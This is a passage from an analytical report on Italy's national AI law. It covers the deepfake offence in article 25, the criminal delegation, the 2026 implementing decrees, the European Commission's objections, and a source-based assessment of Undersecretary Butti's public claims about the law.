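- Universities and research bodies should find it easier to work with companies and take part in regulatory testing.

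The 8 April draft also had a placeholder, in brackets, for a charter of rights for "digital taxpayers". The Senate text leaves it out.

The training was supposed to cost the state nothing extra. The government told Parliament that professionals would pay for their own courses and recover the cost through the fees they charged clients. The Senate's budget office was not convinced about the other training. It asked which resources schools would use, and pointed out that the government's explanation of the higher education criteria covered only the technical institutes, although the criteria also applied to universities.

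### Criminal law: article 25 and the second delegation

Article 25 changes criminal law directly. Its main new offence is unlawfully spreading content that AI has generated or altered and that could deceive others into thinking it is genuine. If this causes unjust harm, the penalty is one to five years in prison. For example, someone who circulated a convincing fake video of a colleague taking a bribe could be charged if the colleague lost a job because of it. An obviously fake video would not qualify, because it would not deceive anyone.

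The article also allows courts to impose longer sentences for existing crimes if the offender used AI as an insidious means, if AI made it harder for the victim or the authorities to respond, or if AI made the consequences worse. Other provisions cover attempts to alter election results with AI-generated material and the use of AI in crimes such as market manipulation.

The criminal delegation would let the government go much further. The 8 April draft has only the delegation on the AI Act, but the cabinet's announcement of 23 April includes the criminal one, so the drafters must have added it between those dates.

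The government again has twelve months to adopt the decrees, which the Prime Minister and the Justice Minister propose. The parliamentary committees have sixty days to give their opinions, after which the government may proceed without them. If the committees' deadline falls in the last thirty days of the delegation or later, the government gets another sixty days.

Under the criteria, the government may create offences for intentionally or negligently failing to adopt or update safety measures when producing, distributing or professionally using AI. It may create other offences for intentional conduct, but only to protect specific interests that existing offences cannot protect adequately. It must provide ways to block and remove illegal AI-generated content, and introduce a heavier penalty for intentional crimes in which AI makes the harm considerably more serious. It may also revise existing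 criminal law and procedure along the same lines.

These limits are fairly loose. The criteria do not set a maximum sentence for any of the new crimes. Under the 2024 bill, a harmful deepfake could lead to five years in prison, but the bill does not specify the possible punishment for a company manager who neglected a safety measure. The criteria also overlap somewhat with article 25, which already contains a general provision for heavier sentences when offenders use AI.

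Article 25 mostly concerns people who use AI to harm others, whereas the delegation also covers developers and professional users who fail to make their systems safe. The second group is harder to regulate, and there is a case for leaving the details to specialists. But Parliament would have much less control over crimes defined by the government than over those in article 25, whose text it could amend.

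### The decrees of 2026

On 10 June 2026 the cabinet gave preliminary approval to two draft legislative decrees. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* reports that Alfredo Mantovano, another undersecretary at the Presidency, announced the decision. The drafts still had to go to the parliamentary committees, the regions and the relevant authorities.

The first decree covers the authorities and training. AgID becomes the notifying authority, while ACN becomes the market surveillance authority and the contact point for the EU. According to the communiqué of the Consiglio dei Ministri (2026), the Bank of Italy, the markets regulator CONSOB and the insurance regulator IVASS would supervise high-risk AI linked to financial services. The data protection authority would have a role in high-risk AI for policing, border control, justice and democracy.

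This arrangement partly answers the complaint about independence, because bodies outside the government would supervise some of the most sensitive uses. It strengthens the other complaint, since even more bodies would share the work. The authorities would report annually to the Presidency through the coordinating committee, which the communiqué places at the Department, so Butti's office would remain central to the system. The decree also uses an option in the AI Act to set maximum fines below the European ones.

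The same draft fills a gap in the bill's rules on work. Employers could not hire, discipline or dismiss someone solely on the basis of automated processing, and a dismissal that broke this rule would be void. Workers could ask for an understandable explanation that covered any influence AI had on the decision.

The draft includes a €100 million plan to train teachers. The delegation in the 2024 text allowed no additional costs, so the money would have to come from existing resources or a separate law.

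The second decree covers police use of AI, compensation and criminal liability. Police could use real-time biometric identification only to prevent specific and serious threats or to find missing people and victims of crimes such as kidnapping and trafficking. They would need permission from a judicial authority, for up to fifteen days at a time, with a faster procedure for emergencies. ANCE reports that people harmed by AI would get access to technical documents and could rely on a presumption that the system had caused the damage. The criteria in the 2024 text did not mention police use or compensation rules of this kind, so these parts must rest on the version of the law Parliament later passed.

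The new crime, article 437-bis of the criminal code, punishes people who fail to adopt safety measures for high-risk AI systems, or who tamper with them, when this creates a concrete danger to life, public safety or the security of the state. Companies can also be liable. The offence covers only high-risk systems and requires at least gross negligence, so an ordinary technical mistake would not be enough. These limits make it considerably narrower than the delegation in the 2024 text would have allowed.

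Nordio rejected the idea that the government was trying to solve everything with criminal law. According to LaPresse, the minister told reporters that the new offence filled gaps left by new technology, and he expected more changes. New criminal laws cannot apply to past conduct, so Nordio thought legislators should use their imagination to anticipate future dangers. However, a crime based on an imagined use of AI is hard to define precisely. Article 437-bis avoids much of this difficulty by requiring a concrete danger.

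It is unclear whether the government had adopted final versions of the decrees by December 2026. The latest report, Zazoom's *Sull’AI l’Italia punta al penale e preoccupa le Big Tech* (2026), briefly summarises a Formiche article from 5 August. It reports that the cabinet had approved the decrees and that large technology companies were worried about the criminal penalties. It does not specify whether the approval was final, and may be referring to the June vote. The normal twelve-month deadline expired in October 2026, although the extensions could have given the government a little longer.

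## How Butti presented the bill, and how his claims hold up

Butti, Nordio and Urso presented the bill to the press in Rome on 23 April 2024, the day the cabinet approved it. Butti told reporters that Italy's was the first government to legislate on AI, that the text complied with the AI Act, and that Italy's G7 partners had been waiting for it. Decode39's *Italy adopts the "world's first" AI law package* also quotes him as saying that the bill "unambiguously defines who draws up the strategy" and who supervises and imposes sanctions. According to Blitz Quotidiano, he called it a good-quality text that everyone concerned, including the ministries, had worked on. Business24 reports that he also said a tax break for AI researchers who move back to Italy would cover people returning from other European countries as well as from the United States.

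The two ministers kept to their own subjects. Nordio warned that AI could do "devastating" harm by making false things real, and described the new offence and the heavier sentences for crimes such as fraud and money laundering. Urso argued that Italy's four million small and medium-sized firms had to be able to use AI fully, and that the billion euros would help start-ups and perhaps produce a national champion.

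Butti also spoke at an event held by ANIA, the insurers' association, where he repeated the claim to be first and added that AI would not wipe out jobs. The Conservative's *The Italian Challenge on AI* (2024), published on 2 May, reports these remarks without dating them. Butti called "today" significant because of the cabinet's vote, which suggests that he spoke on 23 April.

### First in Europe

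Butti made a broad and a narrow version of his claim to be first. In the narrow version, which The Conservative quotes from the insurers' event, he said that no other government in Europe had voted on an AI bill so soon after the European Parliament approved the AI Act. This is probably true, since the Italian cabinet voted 41 days after the Parliament did and the critics of the claim did not name a faster government.

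The broad claim that Italy was the first to legislate on AI was wrong in April 2024, because the cabinet's approval did not make the bill law and other countries already had some rules. Legge Zero's *Il DDL del Governo su IA, spiegato bene*, a newsletter issue published that week, noted that in 2021 Spain had passed the measure setting up its AI agency and Germany had changed its traffic law for self-driving vehicles. It added that being first has no value in itself.

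Parliament took almost seventeen months to pass the bill. The Senate passed an amended version on 20 March 2025. The Chamber of Deputies amended it again and approved it on 25 June by 136 votes to 94, with five abstentions, according to Deputati PD. The Senate gave final approval on 17 September by 77 votes to 55, with two abstentions (Cruciani, *Intelligenza artificiale, sì alla legge. C'è un miliardo*, 18 September 2025). The law took effect on 10 October 2025.

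By then the broad claim was much stronger. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in *Italy Adopts the First National AI Law in Europe* (2025), described Italy as the first EU member state with a "dedicated and comprehensive" national framework for AI. Butti could fairly repeat the claim in Naples on 24 October 2026, when he called the Meloni government the first in Europe with a law on AI (Adnkronos, *Innovazione, Butti*, 2026).

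Italy was first with a national law, but it missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 November 2024 for member states to list the public bodies that protect fundamental rights. Paolucci noted in EU Law Live that many countries had published at least part of their list by then, while Italy had published none of its own.

### Who sets strategy, supervises and sanctions

This claim holds up well for the main tasks. Articles 17 and 18 clearly assign drafting the strategy to the Department, notification to AgID, and inspections and fines to ACN. Many laws that create new powers are less clear.

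The powers of other bodies complicate Butti's account. Under the April bill, the communications regulator AGCOM could fine broadcasters that failed to label AI-generated content. The fines ranged from €10,329 to €258,228, according to Legge Zero. The data protection authority kept its own powers. In June 2025 the Chamber added a further committee to coordinate the public bodies and foundations working on digital innovation and AI, and expressly preserved AGCOM's role in supervising digital services. A company with a problem involving personal data, a video platform and a faulty AI system could still have to deal with three authorities.

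After the final vote, Butti told Cruciani that the Department would have an important role in deciding how and where to direct the billion euros. But the 2024 text gave the Department only representatives on the funds' governing bodies, while the Enterprise Ministry was the investor.

A clear division of tasks also does not guarantee that the two agencies are independent enough, and their independence became one of the points in dispute with Brussels.

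### The ministries' part in the text

The 8 April draft and the impact analysis support Butti on this. Notes in the draft credit passages to several offices, and the analysis lists ministries that took part. The press conference is also consistent with his account, because Nordio and Urso each explained a part of the bill that concerned their own ministry. It is less certain that every ministry concerned had a real say, as the official list has gaps.

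"Everyone" did not include the data protection authority, the Garante Privacy, at least before the cabinet vote. The Garante gave evidence to the Senate on 24 July 2024 and sent its formal opinion to the Presidency on 2 August, more than three months after the cabinet approved the text.

Butti later gave the experts more credit, telling the newspaper Avvenire in September 2025 that "a considerable part" of the work of Gianluigi Greco's committee had gone into the bill (Alfieri, in *Lavoro, ricerca e diritti fondamentali*). That goes further than Benanti's description of the committee's work as "prepolitical". Butti did not name any article of the bill that came from the committee, so his claim is hard to check.

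### A bill instead of a decree

An Italian government that wants to act quickly can issue a decree-law, which takes effect at once but lapses unless Parliament converts it into law within sixty days. According to Il Sussidiario, Butti told the press conference that the government had chosen an ordinary bill because Meloni wanted a real debate in Parliament. Legge Zero criticized much else but agreed with this choice.

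Parliament used the time to make changes that a decree-law would have left little room for. The bill grew from 26 articles to 28, and both chambers changed its substance. The Chamber, for example, extended the bill's parental consent rule to cover the processing of minors' personal data, and removed the requirement that ethics committees approve certain uses of health data for research.

One reservation is that the opposition got little of what it wanted. Three opposition senators, Basso, Nicita and Sensi, had tabled a separate bill, no. 1245, to create an independent AI authority, but the majority kept AgID and ACN. Most of the important changes were made to meet objections from the European Commission. Another reservation is that the last debate was short. Under the Senate's rules, senators could discuss only the Chamber's amendments. They began at 16.36 and voted the same day (Senato della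 Repubblica, *Resoconto stenografico*, 2025). Enrico Borghi of Italia Viva complained of the text's "minimalism".

The other reservation is that Parliament never got to debate the details left to later regulations and decrees. Legge Zero counted seven of these in the April bill, including those under the delegation. The Senate then added a third delegation, on the data, algorithms and mathematical methods used to train AI. So Parliament properly debated the framework, but left more of the detail to the government than the government had originally requested.

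### Whether the bill overlaps with the AI Act

In its communiqué of 23 April, the cabinet said that the bill "does not overlap" with the AI Act but accompanies it in areas that belong to national law. This was a reasonable claim for some of the text, since the AI Act does not name Italy's authorities or set its criminal law.

Camilla Burelli, who teaches EU law at the University of Milan, doubted the wider claim from the start. In *Prime brevi considerazioni sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"* (2024), she found possible conflicts with EU law and thought the national measure was badly timed. The cabinet had approved it four weeks before the member states' governments adopted the AI Act.

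In *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, Burelli (2025) bases her main argument on how EU regulations work. They apply directly, so a member state should not restate them in its own law, because people may then mistake a European rule for an Italian one. It also may not add stricter duties where the regulation has already settled the matter. In her view, the labelling article did both. The AI Act already requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable, and the Italian bill would have added a visible "IA" mark at fixed moments in a broadcast. She considered the article's removal urgent.

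She made a similar argument about the courts. The AI Act treats AI as high-risk when a judicial authority uses it to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Article 14 of the bill restricted every kind of AI in judicial work, including systems that European law treats as harmless.

Any extra Italian duty is suspect if the AI Act harmonises national law completely. But the Act leaves member states a good deal of room in places, and Burelli herself accepted that its harmonisation is perhaps not "maximum" in the strict sense. That helps the government's case on the sector rules but does little for its case on the label, where the two laws regulated the same thing.

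The Commission reached a similar conclusion. Italy notified it of the bill on 2 August 2024, and in early November the Commission replied with a "detailed opinion", a formal warning that a draft national rule may breach EU law. A country that ignores one can face infringement proceedings.

Accounts of this opinion differ. Burelli, relying on a parliamentary record, says it covered only the preference for Italian data centres and the labelling article, the two parts that counted as technical rules. Hogan Lovells' *AI Legislation*, a law firm's summary, lists objections to most of the bill. The longer list is probably right, since Parliament later changed several of the other provisions in just the way Hogan Lovells describes. The Commission may have objected formally to the two technical rules and commented on the rest.

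The table compares the Commission's points, as Hogan Lovells reports them, with the changes that Giulia Agrati, another EU lawyer at Milan, describes in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (2025).

| Senate text of May 2024 | The Commission's point | What Parliament did |
|---|---|---|
| Its own definition of "AI models" (article 2) | Use the EU definition | Referred to the AI Act |
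| Preference for suppliers that keep "critical data" in Italy (article 5) | Limit the term to national security | Changed it to "strategic data"; buyers "may" prefer such suppliers |
| Patients' right to know about AI's use, benefits and logic (article 7) | Keep only the information on its use | Kept only that |
| Professionals may use AI only for support tasks (article 12) | Drop limits on systems that are not high-risk | Softened the wording slightly |
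| Closed list of uses in the courts (article 14) | Allow AI if it does not harm fundamental rights | Removed the list; judges still make every decision |
| AgID and ACN as national authorities (article 18) | Ensure their independence | Kept both agencies |
| "IA" label on broadcast content (article 23) | Rely on the AI Act's own rules | Deleted the article |

Patients lost the right to learn about the logic behind an AI system's decisions, although EU data protection law still gives them some protection when the processing is automated.

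The point about independence led to the least change. According to a coalition of digital rights groups, the Commission asked for the standard that EU law sets for data protection authorities in policing: no outside instructions, a transparent appointment procedure, their own staff and a separate budget. In *Motivazioni e Caratteristiche dell'Autorità Nazionale per l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2025), Privacy Network, The Good Lobby and Centro Hermes argued that this standard rules out agencies that follow government policy. They conceded that the directive that sets it lets governments appoint an authority's members. The government could therefore argue that appointing an agency's members doesn't by itself show that the agency lacks independence, but it would still have to explain how agencies under its direction take no instructions.

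Senators also made one problem worse by adding a rule that AI systems for public use must run on servers in Italy, months after the Commission had objected to a mere preference for Italian data centres. The legislation committee of the Chamber of Deputies noted that the AI Act contains no such duty, and the Chamber removed the rule in June. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Italy plans to set up AI coordination committee* that the bill now also specified that it added no obligations to those in the AI Act.

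Butti was too confident when he told Espansione TV in spring 2025 that the bill was "absolutely coherent" with the AI Act, because the bill still contained the server rule. After the final vote he called the law "complementary" to the Act, which is easier to defend. To support this, he rightly said that criminal liability is largely a national matter. But he also told both newspapers that the law dealt with defence and security, when its main provision on those subjects exempts the armed forces and the intelligence services from the law.

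Agrati thought Parliament had met most of the Commission's objections, but she still saw a risk of infringement proceedings. The preference for Italian data centres remains in a weaker form. She also worried about a clause that refers to the AI Act for whatever the Italian law does not expressly cover, because officials might conclude that the European rules come second. Burelli was harsher. Even apart from the conflicts, she considered the parts she had examined superfluous and mainly political in purpose.

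### Jobs

Butti told the insurers that some people had expected the internet to destroy jobs, that it had not done so, and that with AI "it will have to be the same". The quoted phrase sounds as much like an aim as a forecast.

He was presumably talking about employment as a whole, since some people, such as travel agency staff, did lose their jobs because of the internet. Read that way, the comparison is fair but weak. The internet spread everywhere without causing mass unemployment, but AI may not follow the same course because it does some of the work itself. The government also treated the question as open, since its bill set up an observatory to monitor the effect on jobs.

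Critics mainly argued that the bill did little to make the prediction come true. In the final Senate debate, the Democratic senator Susanna Camusso cited figures from CNEL, the national council for the economy and labour, showing that 4.7% of Italian firms with more than ten employees invested in AI and only 25.9% of firms invested in training for technological and digital innovation. She argued that many older workers would need basic digital training before AI could be of much use to them. The trade union confederation CGIL (2025) told the Chamber that Industry 4.0, an earlier programme of business incentives, had shown that public money without conditions creates few jobs.

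None of this proves Butti wrong, because too few Italian firms were yet investing in AI to test his prediction much.

### What changed by 2026

Butti continued to say that Italy was first and that people come before technology, but his tone on risk changed. At a Chamber hearing on 27 May 2025 he accepted the need to act on the quality of the data that AI systems use, because these systems can produce unfair or harmful results for particular groups. Associations of film and television writers welcomed this in CinemaItaliano.info's *AIDAC, 100A, ANAC e WGI*. By September he was also discussing deepfakes, which he had left to Nordio in 2024, and proposing a round-the-clock task force to deal with manipulated content.

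Butti was most direct in an interview with the weekly Panorama on 1 October 2025, where he said that the risks of AI were "enormous" and that it had needed boundaries (Da Rold, in *Butti*). He argued that these boundaries were good for business because firms would know the rules and their responsibilities in advance. He had earlier answered critics who found the law vague, saying in Avvenire that it already provided a billion euros and named two agencies. His reply is fair on money and institutions, but it does not make the law's general principles more precise.

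His view of regulation was less steady in 2026. In June, when a new committee met to update the national strategy, he said that Italy could innovate forcefully "but without superficiality" (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Governo*). In Naples in October, he called for rules, laws and sanctions. In Rome on 26 November, he warned that rules risk becoming obsolete before anyone approves them, and summed up the government's approach as "fewer norms, more vision" (Adnkronos' *Butti*).

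The two positions are compatible if he meant a few firm rules that last, but the warning also fits his own bill fairly well. Agrati had made a similar point in July 2025, when she feared that the Italian law would be "already old" from the start because the Commission had not yet written much of the AI Act's detail.

Butti moved from predicting AI's effects on work to talking about monitoring them. In the Panorama interview, he presented the observatory as a way to follow those effects and defend workers' dignity. He did not mention jobs in the remarks that Adnkronos quoted from Naples and Rome. In Rome, he used the transatlantic telegraph cable of 1866 to illustrate how fast technology can change people's lives.
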